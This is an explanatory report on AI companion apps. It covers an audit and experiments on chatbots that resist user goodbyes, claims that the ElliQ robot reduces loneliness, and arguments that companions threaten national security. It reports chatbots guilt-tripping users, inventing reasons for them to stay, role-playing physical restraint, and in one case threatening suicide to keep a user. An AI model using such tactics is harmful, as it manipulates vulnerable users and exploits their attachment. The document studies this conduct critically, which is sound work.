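The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user and exchange four messages with a chatbot. They then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, starting a fresh conversation or account each time so that the chatbot could not draw on earlier conversations. The paper's summary describes these exchanges as "real farewells", although the user was simulated.

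Two people then read each reply and judged whether it was manipulative. Their agreement scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is complete agreement.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness, would lower it to 31%. With 200 goodbyes per app, chance could explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Talkie, or between Replika and Character.AI, but not the gap between the highest and lowest apps. Flourish's true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

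Some of the differences may come from how the researchers tested each app. They used a programming interface (API) for Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest shares, so they would have missed any behaviour that appears only in the ordinary app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they picked popular characters at random, so those results depend partly on which ones they picked.

De Freitas also has a financial interest in Flourish, the app that did best. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discloses that he advises its maker and holds shares in the company. That doesn't make the zero reported for Flourish wrong, but it is a good reason for an outside team to check it, which could be done in an afternoon.

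### Six ways of holding on

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The examples below are invented.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "Off already? You'd only just started telling me about your trip." | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I'll be sitting here alone until you come back." | 21% |
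| Pressure to respond: questions that demand an answer | "Why? Who are you going to see?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: a reward for staying | "I wrote you a poem today. Want to read it first?" | 16% |
| Restraint: the user may not leave without permission | "*blocks the door* You're staying here." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | "So what did your sister say about the flat?" | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

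"Manipulation" is a strong word for some of these replies. The mildest category, premature exit, covers remarks like "off already?", which friends also say at the door. The coders' close agreement shows that the categories were clear, but not that every reply in them was sinister. Still, the overall finding does not depend on premature exit, which appeared in about 128 of the 374 manipulative replies. The other 246 or so used only other tactics, and they make up about a quarter of all goodbyes on the five apps.

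Other researchers have since examined related behaviour without repeating the test. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, and found that Replika consistently answered vulnerable users with questions and stayed present. A question that comforts someone in distress can pressure someone who is trying to leave, so an audit has to consider when a message is sent as well as its wording. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language model to grade chatbots for engagement hooks such as cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence. It also counts "I'm always here for you" as a hook, though the 2025 scheme would accept it as a kind goodbye. De Freitas's 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, still relies on the original audit as its direct evidence.

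### How much longer people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4. The software then told participants their required time was over and asked them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics, assigned at random. The experiment did not test the sixth tactic, which is to ignore the goodbye. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

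| Jessie's reply | Average time after the reply | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five tactics beat the friendly farewell on every measure. The paper's headline claim that manipulation increases engagement "up to 14x" refers to messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Participants sent an average of 3.37 more messages than the control group's 0.23, an increase of more than 14 times. The multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone wrote back after a friendly farewell. In the fear-of-missing-out condition, Jessie said it wanted to say "one more thing", and anyone who wanted to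 hear it had to reply, which partly guaranteed a higher message count.

Much of the extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave, though a company that counted messages would record it as interest in its product. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. About 43% of participants answered politely. Some reassured a chatbot that had just pleaded with them, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock.

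The software told participants in this experiment to say goodbye, so they had not decided to leave. Random assignment makes the comparison between replies fair, but the extra time people stayed may be different in ordinary use. A person late for work would probably ignore Jessie's hint, while someone who had talked to the same companion every night for a year might stay much longer.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

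After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. In a mediation analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger was linked to more messages and words for all five tactics but not to more time, which suggests that angry participants complained in short bursts. One participant asked whether the chatbot was threatening them after it described grabbing their arm. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

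A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to match the US population, compared a friendly farewell with the fear-of-missing-out reply after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The tactic worked equally well at both lengths. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, so people stayed longer even though they didn't expect to enjoy themselves more.

It is less clear why the tactic works. Differences in reported curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of added time in the second experiment. If the tactic added about 82 seconds, as it did in the first, more than nine-tenths of the effect came from something else. Politeness is an obvious candidate, since many people answered courteously, but the questionnaires did not measure it. The finding on guilt also applies only to strangers, as the researchers acknowledge, because few people feel guilty about leaving someone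 they met 15 minutes earlier.

### Whether the tactics drive users away

Heavy-handed tactics may harm a company more than they help it. In a third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app, read one goodbye and the chatbot's reply, and rated on a 100-point scale how strongly they intended to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. People were also more willing to warn others about the app after these three tactics.

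The premature exit and fear of missing out tactics did not significantly increase participants' intention to quit, although participants rated both as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The neutral reply was curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), and the two tactics might have looked worse beside a warmer one. The experiment did not measure trust directly, and what people say they would do about an imaginary app is weak evidence of whether they would delete a companion they are fond of.

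Appealing to fear of missing out was therefore the most effective tactic and among the least harmful to the company. Interviewed in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas calls tactics that people don't recognise as manipulation "particularly pernicious" and suggests that regulators may want to define which of them are acceptable. In the audit, fear of missing out appeared in only about 6% of goodbyes on the five apps, so companies had not yet converged on it by 2025.

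Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. A newer analysis by the team, summarised in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), found that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intention to manipulate them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had started avoiding character chatbots after learning about manipulative goodbyes.

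### Deliberate design or learned behaviour

The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote but could not show why. A company might have instructed its chatbot to plead with departing users, or the behaviour could have emerged from training without anyone asking for it. A teasing "before you go", for example, would probably have scored well with Chai's 2023 reward model because it prompts the user to write again. The model might also be imitating the romantic fiction it was trained on, in which lovers often seize each other by the wrist. On Character.AI, a clingy reply may also come from a personality that another user invented.

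The results do not clearly support the idea that engagement training is responsible. Chai openly optimised for engagement, yet it had the lowest share of the five apps. Its chatbots may have changed since 2023, and the version available to programmers may not behave like the one in the app. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Companies' written instructions and a comparison of the same model before and after engagement training would help to settle it.

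The origin of the behaviour affects how much blame a company deserves more than it affects what the company should do. Whatever the cause, any of these companies could run the same test on its own chatbot and remove the behaviour.

### Goodbyes in long relationships

The experiments used strangers, but people who have grown attached to a companion are of most concern. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When another woman tried to end a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. The character came from a book in which he had a mental illness, which fits the idea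 that some of this behaviour is role-play. The threat still frightened her, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship.

Gentler versions were also common. One man's ChatGPT companion would wish him a good day at school and add that it wanted to hear about it that evening. This lets him leave but gives him a reason to return, so an audit that checks only for attempts to delay the user's departure would probably not flag it.

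Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, so the interviews cannot show how common such episodes are. They do show that a plea from a long-standing companion can make someone hesitate in a way that Jessie's could not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that this is because people want to look after those they are attached to, as well as be comforted by them, and a chatbot that acts hurt appeals to their wish to give care. The theory predicts that guilt appeals should work better on more attached users, but nobody has yet tested this. In the experiment with strangers, guilt appeals added the least time of any tactic.

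### From a longer conversation to loneliness

None of the experiments measured loneliness, and the extra time alone is too short to displace much human contact. A manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds on average, when each tactic's effect is weighted by how often it appeared in the audit. Since 37% of goodbyes received such a reply, the average is about 15 extra seconds per goodbye. Even several goodbyes a day would add only about 1% to the 93 minutes a day that Character.AI's users averaged in 2024.

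If manipulative goodbyes make people lonelier, they must do it mainly in some way other than delaying the user's exit. One possibility, based on the caregiving theory, is that a user who feels responsible for a chatbot gives it attention that would otherwise go to friends. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed was visiting her boyfriend when her AI companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it. Repeated over months, such messages could strain a relationship far more than a delayed exit, but they could also irritate users into deleting the app.

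An app that doesn't pressure users to stay when they say goodbye may still try to bring them back. Flourish, for example, rewards users with badges and with streaks, which count consecutive days of use. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found that game-like rewards were prevalent.

Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 American students to use Flourish for six weeks or join a waiting list, and loneliness fell slightly faster among those with the app. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app. The students on the waiting list had no substitute activity, so part of the improvement may reflect app users' expectations. It is also unclear from the trial whether the app's goodbyes contributed, because its chatbot recommended activities, such as complimenting someone, that could have reduced loneliness on their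 own.

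## ElliQ: a companion robot for older people living alone

ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot that the Israeli company Intuition Robotics designed to relieve loneliness in old age. Several American states give it to older people for free, and in 2023 New York's Office for the Aging announced that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95%. That figure comes from a sample of 107 people with no comparison group. Many users are fond of ElliQ and say it helps them, but their answers cannot show how lonely they would have been without it.

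### A robot that speaks first

ElliQ has a touch screen and a lamp-like head that turns towards the user and lights up during conversation. As Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) explain in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, the robot senses its surroundings through a camera and microphone. Its software uses the person's habits, interests and earlier conversations to choose when to speak and what to suggest. It might greet someone in the morning, remind them to take a pill, then propose a game, a stretching exercise or a video call to a relative.

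In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years. He uses it to play bingo with hundreds of other older people and says it is like having somebody living with him, though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. Broadbent and colleagues report that prompts several times a day surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots intrusive or patronising.

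Companion apps also send unprompted messages, often to bring the user back to the app, whereas ElliQ's prompts can direct the user to other people. When Monica Perez, who had no family nearby, told the device that she felt "blue" because her friends lived so far away, it suggested a virtual get-together and perhaps a visit one day, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report.

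### Who pays

Private customers pay $250 to start and at least $40 a month. In New York the state pays instead. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) put the cost at $1.4 million over two years, and by 2024 the programme had become a regular budget item of about $700,000 a year. That is about $65 a month for each of the roughly 900 devices the state had handed out by then, close to the retail price.

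Intuition Robotics charges a subscription, so an extra hour of conversation earns it nothing directly, whereas an app funded by advertising or paid extras earns more when people use it more. The company needs the agency to renew, and the agency wants older people to stay well and live at home for longer. Public funding also brings scrutiny. Two state legislators told the Times they were concerned about how companies use the personal data such devices collect.

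However, the agency can judge the device only by the evidence it receives, and much of the published evidence is about usage. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) explains what the 95% reduction in loneliness means by citing more than 30 interactions a day. Broadbent and colleagues suggest measuring a user's "trust" in ElliQ by how often, consistently and deeply the person interacts with it. A supplier that relies on usage figures to show its value has a reason to raise them, even if it earns nothing from each minute of use.

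Reported use of ElliQ is modest so far. According to The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*, the state reported 23 minutes of use a day. That is about a quarter of the 93 minutes that Character.AI's users averaged. The 23 minutes were spread over 30 interactions, or about 46 seconds each. ElliQ starts many of these interactions, so their number partly reflects how often the company has programmed it to speak.

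### What New York measured

Caseworkers at local offices for the aging chose the participants. They looked for isolated people, using questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?", which closely resembles a statement on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. They excluded people with dementia and consulted any caregivers. One caseworker told Newsday that she had taken a device back from a man whose cognitive problems made him unsuitable.

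On 1 August 2023 the agency and the company published a press release, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. Taken literally, the title means that users' loneliness almost disappeared. Someone who scored 50 on the UCLA scale, which starts at 20, would have to fall to 21.5. The Times reports, more plausibly, that 95% of users called the robot "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". Someone who felt only slightly less lonely, or who was still very lonely, could agree with that.

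The 95% figure also comes from far fewer people than news reports suggest. Osmonbekov describes a pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used the device and loneliness declined, but 1,000 is roughly the number of devices the state eventually distributed. Broadbent and colleagues report that the 95% came from a sample of 107 people who had owned an ElliQ for at least 30 days, so about 102 people answered favourably. Nearly two months after the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 of a planned 834 people had received a device.

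Even a real fall in loneliness among those 107 people would not show that ElliQ caused it. Caseworkers looked for people at a low point, who often improve anyway. Dorothy Elicati, whom several news reports quote, lost her husband of 65 years in November 2022 and credits ElliQ with getting her through the following months. She may be right, but grief often eases somewhat with time. The state also reported less loneliness among 70% of the people it gave animatronic cats and dogs, which cannot hold a conversation. Either very simple devices help most people, or surveys like this produce high numbers for almost anything people like.

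New York's caseworkers asked about loneliness before handing over the device, so they could have asked the same questions afterwards and reported the change.

### The survey behind the 56%

Broadbent and colleagues' own data come from 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, including New York's, family clinics and Meals on Wheels. The programmes approached 278 users, and 173 answered. They had owned an ElliQ for more than nine months on average. According to Ackerman of IEEE Spectrum, people tend to tire of social robots after a month or two, so novelty alone does not explain the users' answers.

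Respondents used the robot on more days than people who did not reply, so they were probably more satisfied. The last column below shows the worst case, in which none of the 105 non-respondents would have agreed.

| Answer | Share of the 173 who replied | Share of all 278 in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Felt less lonely when the robot was with them | 80% | 50% |
| Quality of life was better or very much better | 74% | 46% |
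| The robot helped them connect to other people | 56% | 35% |

If respondents answered honestly, and the people who did not reply would have agreed less often, the true shares lie between the two columns. But ElliQ itself asked the questions, and many users thought of it as a friend. People may hesitate to tell a friend that its company does not help. Feeling less lonely "when the robot was with them" also describes relief in the moment, which may not last. Experiments with younger adults have found the same kind of relief.

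Demaitre (2024), *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, presents the 56% as an increase in people's connections with others, and as a sign that robots bring people together rather than replace human contact. The survey supports a weaker conclusion, because nobody counted users' contacts before and after they got ElliQ. A user who makes one video call a month through ElliQ could truthfully say that it helps them connect, even if they now see fewer people in person.

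Demaitre also writes that the study had "randomized controls", but the paper describes no control group and calls for randomised trials. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told Demaitre that the company had mainly run the study itself. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, co-wrote the paper. As a next step, Broadbent proposed a trial with "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

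### Studies of other devices

At the University of Nebraska, Valerie Jones and colleagues gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone, and asked them to use the devices for at least 30 minutes a day. Bennett reports that loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among people whose Echo had a screen. One man used the screen to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time. Calls like that could explain the screen's advantage, which would mean the benefit came more from relatives than from Alexa. Everyone in the study received an Echo, so, like the ElliQ surveys, it had no comparison group.

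*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a Korean study that allocated 30 older people living alone to an AI care robot and 30 to a control group. After two months, loneliness, isolation and depression had all improved more in the robot group. This is better evidence than anything published about ElliQ, although groups of 30 can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 0.7 SD. The review also describes a study of Hyodol, another care robot, in which changes in loneliness were not statistically significant.

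Baisch and Kolling (2026), in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, found that longer use appeared to make older people less accepting of the robot, especially if they were lonely. They suggest that interacting with an artificial companion may remind lonely people of what they lack.

The independent trial closest to Broadbent's proposal took place in and around Tokyo. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 or over, all living alone, to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks or to wait for it. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* reports that only six dropped out, so researchers can run such trials with the people ElliQ is meant for. But human operators talked to participants through BOCCO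 emo, and relatives could too, so the trial tested human contact delivered by a robot and provides little evidence about a machine that composes its own conversation.

### What would confirm the claims

New York had an unusually good opportunity to test ElliQ, because it funded more than 800 devices and took over a year to deliver them. It could have used a lottery to decide who received one first, with those still waiting as the control group. With 417 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations. A person, not the robot, would need to ask the questions, and researchers would have to follow everyone, including people who returned the device. They would also need to count visits and outings, because a user could feel less lonely while becoming more isolated.

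Comparing ElliQ owners only with people on a waiting list would not show which part of the package works. Owners also receive video calling, telephone support and sometimes a technician's visit, all of which involve people. Adding a group with an ordinary tablet and the same support would help separate the companion's effect from that of the other services. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine trial in long-term care homes uses a related design, comparing a robot that moves around and starts interactions with the same robot in a quiet mode. This isolates the feature that Intuition Robotics considers most important. The Sealy Center on Aging in Texas announced in October 2026 that an initiative there would evaluate technologies for isolated older people.

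### Replacing human care

Critics fear that users might lose interest in other people. This may have happened to Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in a senior living facility in Elmira. She told WAMC that she had skipped bingo night to chat with ElliQ, which she liked more than the other players. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness in older adults, warned that very lonely people are already less inclined to talk to others, so an artificial companion could harm their social lives.

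Families and carers might also withdraw. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, a 2020 paper quoted by The Altamont Enterprise, argues that relatives may visit less if they believe a robot is meeting an older person's needs. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites mixed research, with some work suggesting that robots for remote communication may replace in-person visits with virtual ones and other work suggesting that they may reduce loneliness. The video call to a niece is a clear gain if they would otherwise have had no contact, but a loss if it replaces a visit.

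Defenders reply that many users would otherwise have nobody. Perez often spent weeks or months alone in her flat before she got ElliQ. Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025) notes that most countries have too few care workers. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that a chatbot cannot replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". In Desai's *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (2026), the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler calls AI a supplement for people living alone, though not a perfect substitute for company.

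Both sides can be right about different people. The defenders' argument fits Perez well and Lipham poorly, because Lipham had a bingo night downstairs and a visiting volunteer. This suggests that agencies should choose who gets a robot based more on isolation than on loneliness. Someone who feels lonely despite having company nearby may need help joining in, and a robot gives them a reason to stay at home.

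ElliQ's honesty is also in dispute. Skuler says that ElliQ looks nothing like a human so that users know what it is, and that it regularly reminds them. If someone says "I love you", it might reply that this makes its processor overheat. But it also told Elicati, "I think we're friends now", and asked to call her Peanut, which Kirk and colleagues would count as relationship-seeking. Despite the reminders, Lipham was fairly sure that ElliQ loved her back.

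Whether ElliQ's users would otherwise have no company depends partly on budgets. New York spends $65 a month on each device, which would buy about two and a half hours of a paid visitor's time, assuming a cost of $25 an hour. The robot is used for roughly ten hours a month. An hour with a person may be worth far more, and the Canadian students' results suggest it is, but no trial has compared visitors with ElliQ. New York does not appear to be cutting human services to pay for robots. In *Testimony of Greg Olsen* (2025), the head of the state's Office for the Aging told legislators that the governor's budget included $45 million for older people's unmet needs, more than 60 times the annual cost of ElliQ.

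## The claim that loneliness is a national security threat

Since 2023, former officials, journalists and policy groups in the United States have argued that loneliness threatens national security as well as health, and that AI companions add to the threat. The argument combines several claims that need different evidence. Some people with access to secrets have passed them to online acquaintances, and a few men confided in chatbots before turning to violence. But nobody has measured how much loneliness raises the risk of leaks or violence, and the argument's main advocates cite no case of a foreign government exploiting a companion app.

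### From a lonely airman to a foreign app

In April 2023 the public learned that Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had shared top-secret documents about the war in Ukraine on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. In a Military Times article that May, *Has loneliness become a national security issue?*, the retired brigadier general Jack Hammond described Teixeira as a socially awkward man with low self-esteem who was showing off to teenagers. Hammond wanted the government to screen for loneliness, poor self-esteem and grandiose narcissism. People who showed these traits would lose access to classified information and receive help.

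E. M. Liddick, an army veteran, replied to Hammond in *Stigmatization, not loneliness, is the true national security threat* (Military Times, 2023). He objected that Hammond had neither defined loneliness, which can follow a divorce or a change of job, nor explained who would decide when it becomes dangerous. He also thought the proposal would make the country less safe, because people who fear losing their security clearance avoid treatment. He cited a 2015 paper which found that at least 60% of military personnel who could benefit from professional treatment do not get it, partly because of stigma.

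That July, the intelligence analyst Remaya Campbell (2023) extended the argument to chatbots in *Chatbot Honeypot*, an article for Scientific American. In espionage, a honeypot is someone who uses romance or sex to obtain secrets. Campbell worried that employees looking for sympathy after a bad day might unintentionally reveal secrets to a chatbot. She argued that people with security clearances may find chatbots especially attractive because they cannot discuss their work with family or friends.

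Natalia Antonova (2024) also discussed lonely employees in her *Foreign Policy* article "Loneliness Is a National Security Crisis". Unlike Hammond, she mainly wanted to support people who already have clearances, for instance by letting them disconnect from work messages so they have time for other relationships.

More recent proposals focus on who controls the apps. According to NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in AI, wants to ban companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and wants American intelligence agencies to explore their own use of companions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, took up the subject when China introduced rules against emotional dependence on chatbots. In FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions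 as a National Security Risk* (2026), Siskind and Ummettala propose that the Federal Trade Commission share what it learns about companion apps with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Their brief does not mention loneliness, so evidence about lonely employees does little to support it.

### Lonely people with access to secrets

Hammond and Antonova argue that lonely people crave attention and approval, and that some will give up secrets to get them. The best public evidence is Ursula Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal. Wilder identifies three conditions for espionage: a personality problem such as narcissism, an acute personal crisis, and an opportunity to pass information to someone who wants it. American intelligence researchers based much of this account on interviews with more than 40 imprisoned spies.

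Loneliness could contribute to a crisis or make someone easier to manipulate. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was exposed as a spy for Moscow, the agency surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees. They ranked loneliness among the most important vulnerabilities, along with frustrated ambition, a desire for revenge and feeling unrecognised.

The survey measured what employees believed, not how often lonely people spy. Interviews with spies also cannot show whether spies were lonelier than colleagues who stayed loyal. Wilder cautions that warning signs look obvious in hindsight, although many people who show them never spy.

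Antonova chose her cases to illustrate loneliness, and some fit only loosely. One involves a married couple accused of offering information to Russia, though she acknowledges that a wish to feel important seems to explain their case better. Other spies wanted money. The navy spy John Walker said that "money solves everything", and Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole Open to Work for America's Enemies* describes how Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, sold military secrets for $42,000.

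Even Teixeira's case is hard to classify. He shared the documents with a circle of online friends, so he was not entirely isolated, and Hammond offers no evidence of how lonely he felt. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, distinguishes espionage, in which someone secretly supplies a hostile party, from leaking, in which someone makes secrets public. Teixeira had no foreign handler and was showing the documents to people he could impress. A chatbot might have given him admiration without spreading the documents, so his case is weak evidence on whether companions increase the danger.

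### Why screening for loneliness would fail

Spies are so rare that screening for loneliness would work badly even if lonely people were much more likely to spy. Wilder reports that 1,220,678 top-secret clearances were active in 2015. The most espionage arrests she gives for any year is 12, in 1984.

Suppose that 12 of the 2015 clearance holders were spies, that half of all holders were lonely, and that loneliness made a person five times as likely to spy. If r is the risk for someone who is not lonely, then:

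(610,339 × r) + (610,339 × 5r) = 12

This gives r = 12 ÷ (6 × 610,339), or about 1 in 305,000. The risk for a lonely person is five times that.

| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance holders | 610,339 | 610,339 |
| Spies | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a person is a spy | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 305,000 |

If all 20 arrests from 1984 and 1985 had happened in one year, the figure for lonely holders would rise to about 1 in 36,600. Under either assumption, Hammond's proposal would remove access from about 610,000 people to stop fewer than 20 spies.

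A stronger link between loneliness and spying would barely change this. If all 12 spies were lonely, only one lonely holder in 51,000 would be a spy. Arrest counts also leave out undetected spies, but even with ten times as many spies as in the table, the figure would be one in 6,100.

The assumption that half of clearance holders are lonely is plausible only under a broad definition of loneliness. In a 2019–2020 survey of 4,069 American veterans, 56.9% felt lonely sometimes or often, but only one in five felt lonely often, according to MDedge's *Veterans and Loneliness*. If a fifth of clearance holders were often lonely and the government removed only them, about 244,000 people would lose access. With the same fivefold risk, the policy would still miss about five of the 12 spies. In practice it would probably miss more, because people who could lose their jobs by admitting to loneliness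 have a good reason to deny it.

The case for prevention is stronger, even with the same invented numbers. If loneliness caused the extra risk, and the government could relieve it in everyone with a clearance, the number of spies would fall from 12 to four. Even one fewer could matter a great deal, since Ames exposed American agents inside Soviet intelligence, and the Soviets executed most of them. Nobody knows whether the true multiplier is five, two or one, but help offered to everyone would benefit lonely employees even if it stopped no spies, so Antonova's proposal makes more sense than Hammond's.

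### Romance fraud

Romance fraud shows more clearly how a need for affection can lead to a loss of secrets. David Slater, a retired army lieutenant colonel, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command in Nebraska. According to SpyTalk's *Online Sex and the Single Leaker*, prosecutors alleged that he passed classified information to someone on a foreign dating website who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. That person's messages mixed endearments with questions about what the screens in a "special room" showed and whether NATO had a secret plan. ClearanceJobs reports that he answered them between February and April 2022, despite extensive training in resisting foreign spies.

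The indictment did not identify a spy service behind the account, so the case does not show that a foreign government was using romance to recruit Slater. Antonova infers his emotional state from his messages and the pages he liked on Facebook. These are weak evidence that he was lonely, because he might have just been flattered.

The fraud also predates ChatGPT and did not require AI, but AI might let a fraudster court more people at once. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* estimates that a Cold War case officer could manage about five agents. In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), Chip Usher, a former CIA officer who works for SCSP, says a computer system could meet tens of thousands of people in a day.

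Meeting people is only the start of recruitment, however. A foreign service would still have to find the few users with useful access and persuade them to abuse it, and a user could report a clumsy approach. Thomas Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, another article in the CIA's journal, argues that intelligence from human sources will still matter.

Foreign intelligence services also have proven methods that don't rely on loneliness. Caleb Lisenbee's *Covert Connections* describes how China uses fake LinkedIn profiles and lucrative job offers to approach current and former American defence staff. An employee who wants a better-paid job may be vulnerable to such an offer even if they aren't lonely.

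An AI companion could protect someone from romance fraud. Wilder notes that online contacts sometimes relieve loneliness and steer people in crisis away from illegal choices. Someone who gets enough affection from a chatbot might ignore a stranger's advances, but being used to intimate online conversations might also make the stranger easier to trust. Researchers have not compared how companion users and other people respond to such advances.

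### Intimate data in foreign hands

Companion apps could also help a foreign intelligence service find and approach targets. If a company stores what users tell its chatbot, a government could obtain those conversations through a legal order, a purchase or a hack. Its intelligence officers could then look for people whose jobs make them useful and learn about their debts, affairs or grievances.

There is good evidence for the early steps. Users often tell companions things they would not tell other people, and Campbell's own chatbot, Jed, asked what she did for a living on the morning she created it. Usher points to Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with security services. Those laws could affect MiniMax, the Shanghai-based maker of Talkie. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax had about $70 million in revenue in 2024, mostly from the American market. About 800,000 people downloaded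 Talkie in a single month.

No one has publicly documented the last step, in which a government uses the conversations against someone. Campbell writes that there was no indication in 2023 that the most popular apps were exploitative, though she thought a malicious one could hide among their many imitators. Usher worries that Chinese intelligence may already be considering such systems or may soon deploy them. Successful spying leaves little public trace, so the lack of a known case is not strong evidence that it has never happened, but without one any estimate of the size of the threat is a guess.

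This danger does not depend on loneliness, since a happily married engineer who asks a chatbot for advice on a project could reveal as much as a lonely one. Wilder calls such unintended disclosure "spilling". Clear instructions about what employees may type into a chatbot would address it more directly than treating their loneliness. Campbell found that no counterintelligence guidance specific to companion apps existed when she wrote.

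A ban on Chinese companion apps, which both SCSP and ChinaTalk favour, would also leave most intimate conversations with AI unaffected if Americans use AI as the British do. Kirk and colleagues found that Britons who sought company or emotional support from AI mostly used general-purpose assistants rather than dedicated companions. This pattern does not support the sharp distinction FDD draws between the two kinds of product.

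Domestic ownership would not make the conversations safe either. Campbell cites a British government warning that outsiders could hack or leak the queries chatbot companies store. A company can also change owners after users have confided in it. Rules limiting how long any company can keep intimate conversations would reduce the risk from hackers and new owners as well as foreign governments.

### Influence over beliefs

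A government that controlled an AI companion could try to change its users' beliefs. ChinaTalk predicts that people will ask their companions whom to vote for and where to protest, and that states able to adjust the answers will sway elections. Usher supports a milder claim with a British study of about 77,000 people, in which conversations with a manipulative AI shifted people's views on issues such as healthcare and crime.

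As Usher describes it, that study shows that chatbots can persuade, but not that lonely people are easier to persuade or that a trusted companion is more persuasive than an unfamiliar assistant. In *How Russian Malign Information Influence Exploits Western Loneliness*, Albin Östervall and Wagnsson argue that loneliness weakens trust and may make people more susceptible to Russian influence, and that Russia both exploits loneliness and makes it worse. They base this hypothesis on existing research from several fields and did not measure how lonely people respond to propaganda.

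Sycophancy complicates the prediction. Kirk and colleagues found that making their chatbot friendlier also made it much more likely to agree with users. An agreeable companion is good at strengthening its user's opinions but poorly suited to changing them. A government that wanted to change users' views would have to make the chatbot disagree with them, which might drive some users away.

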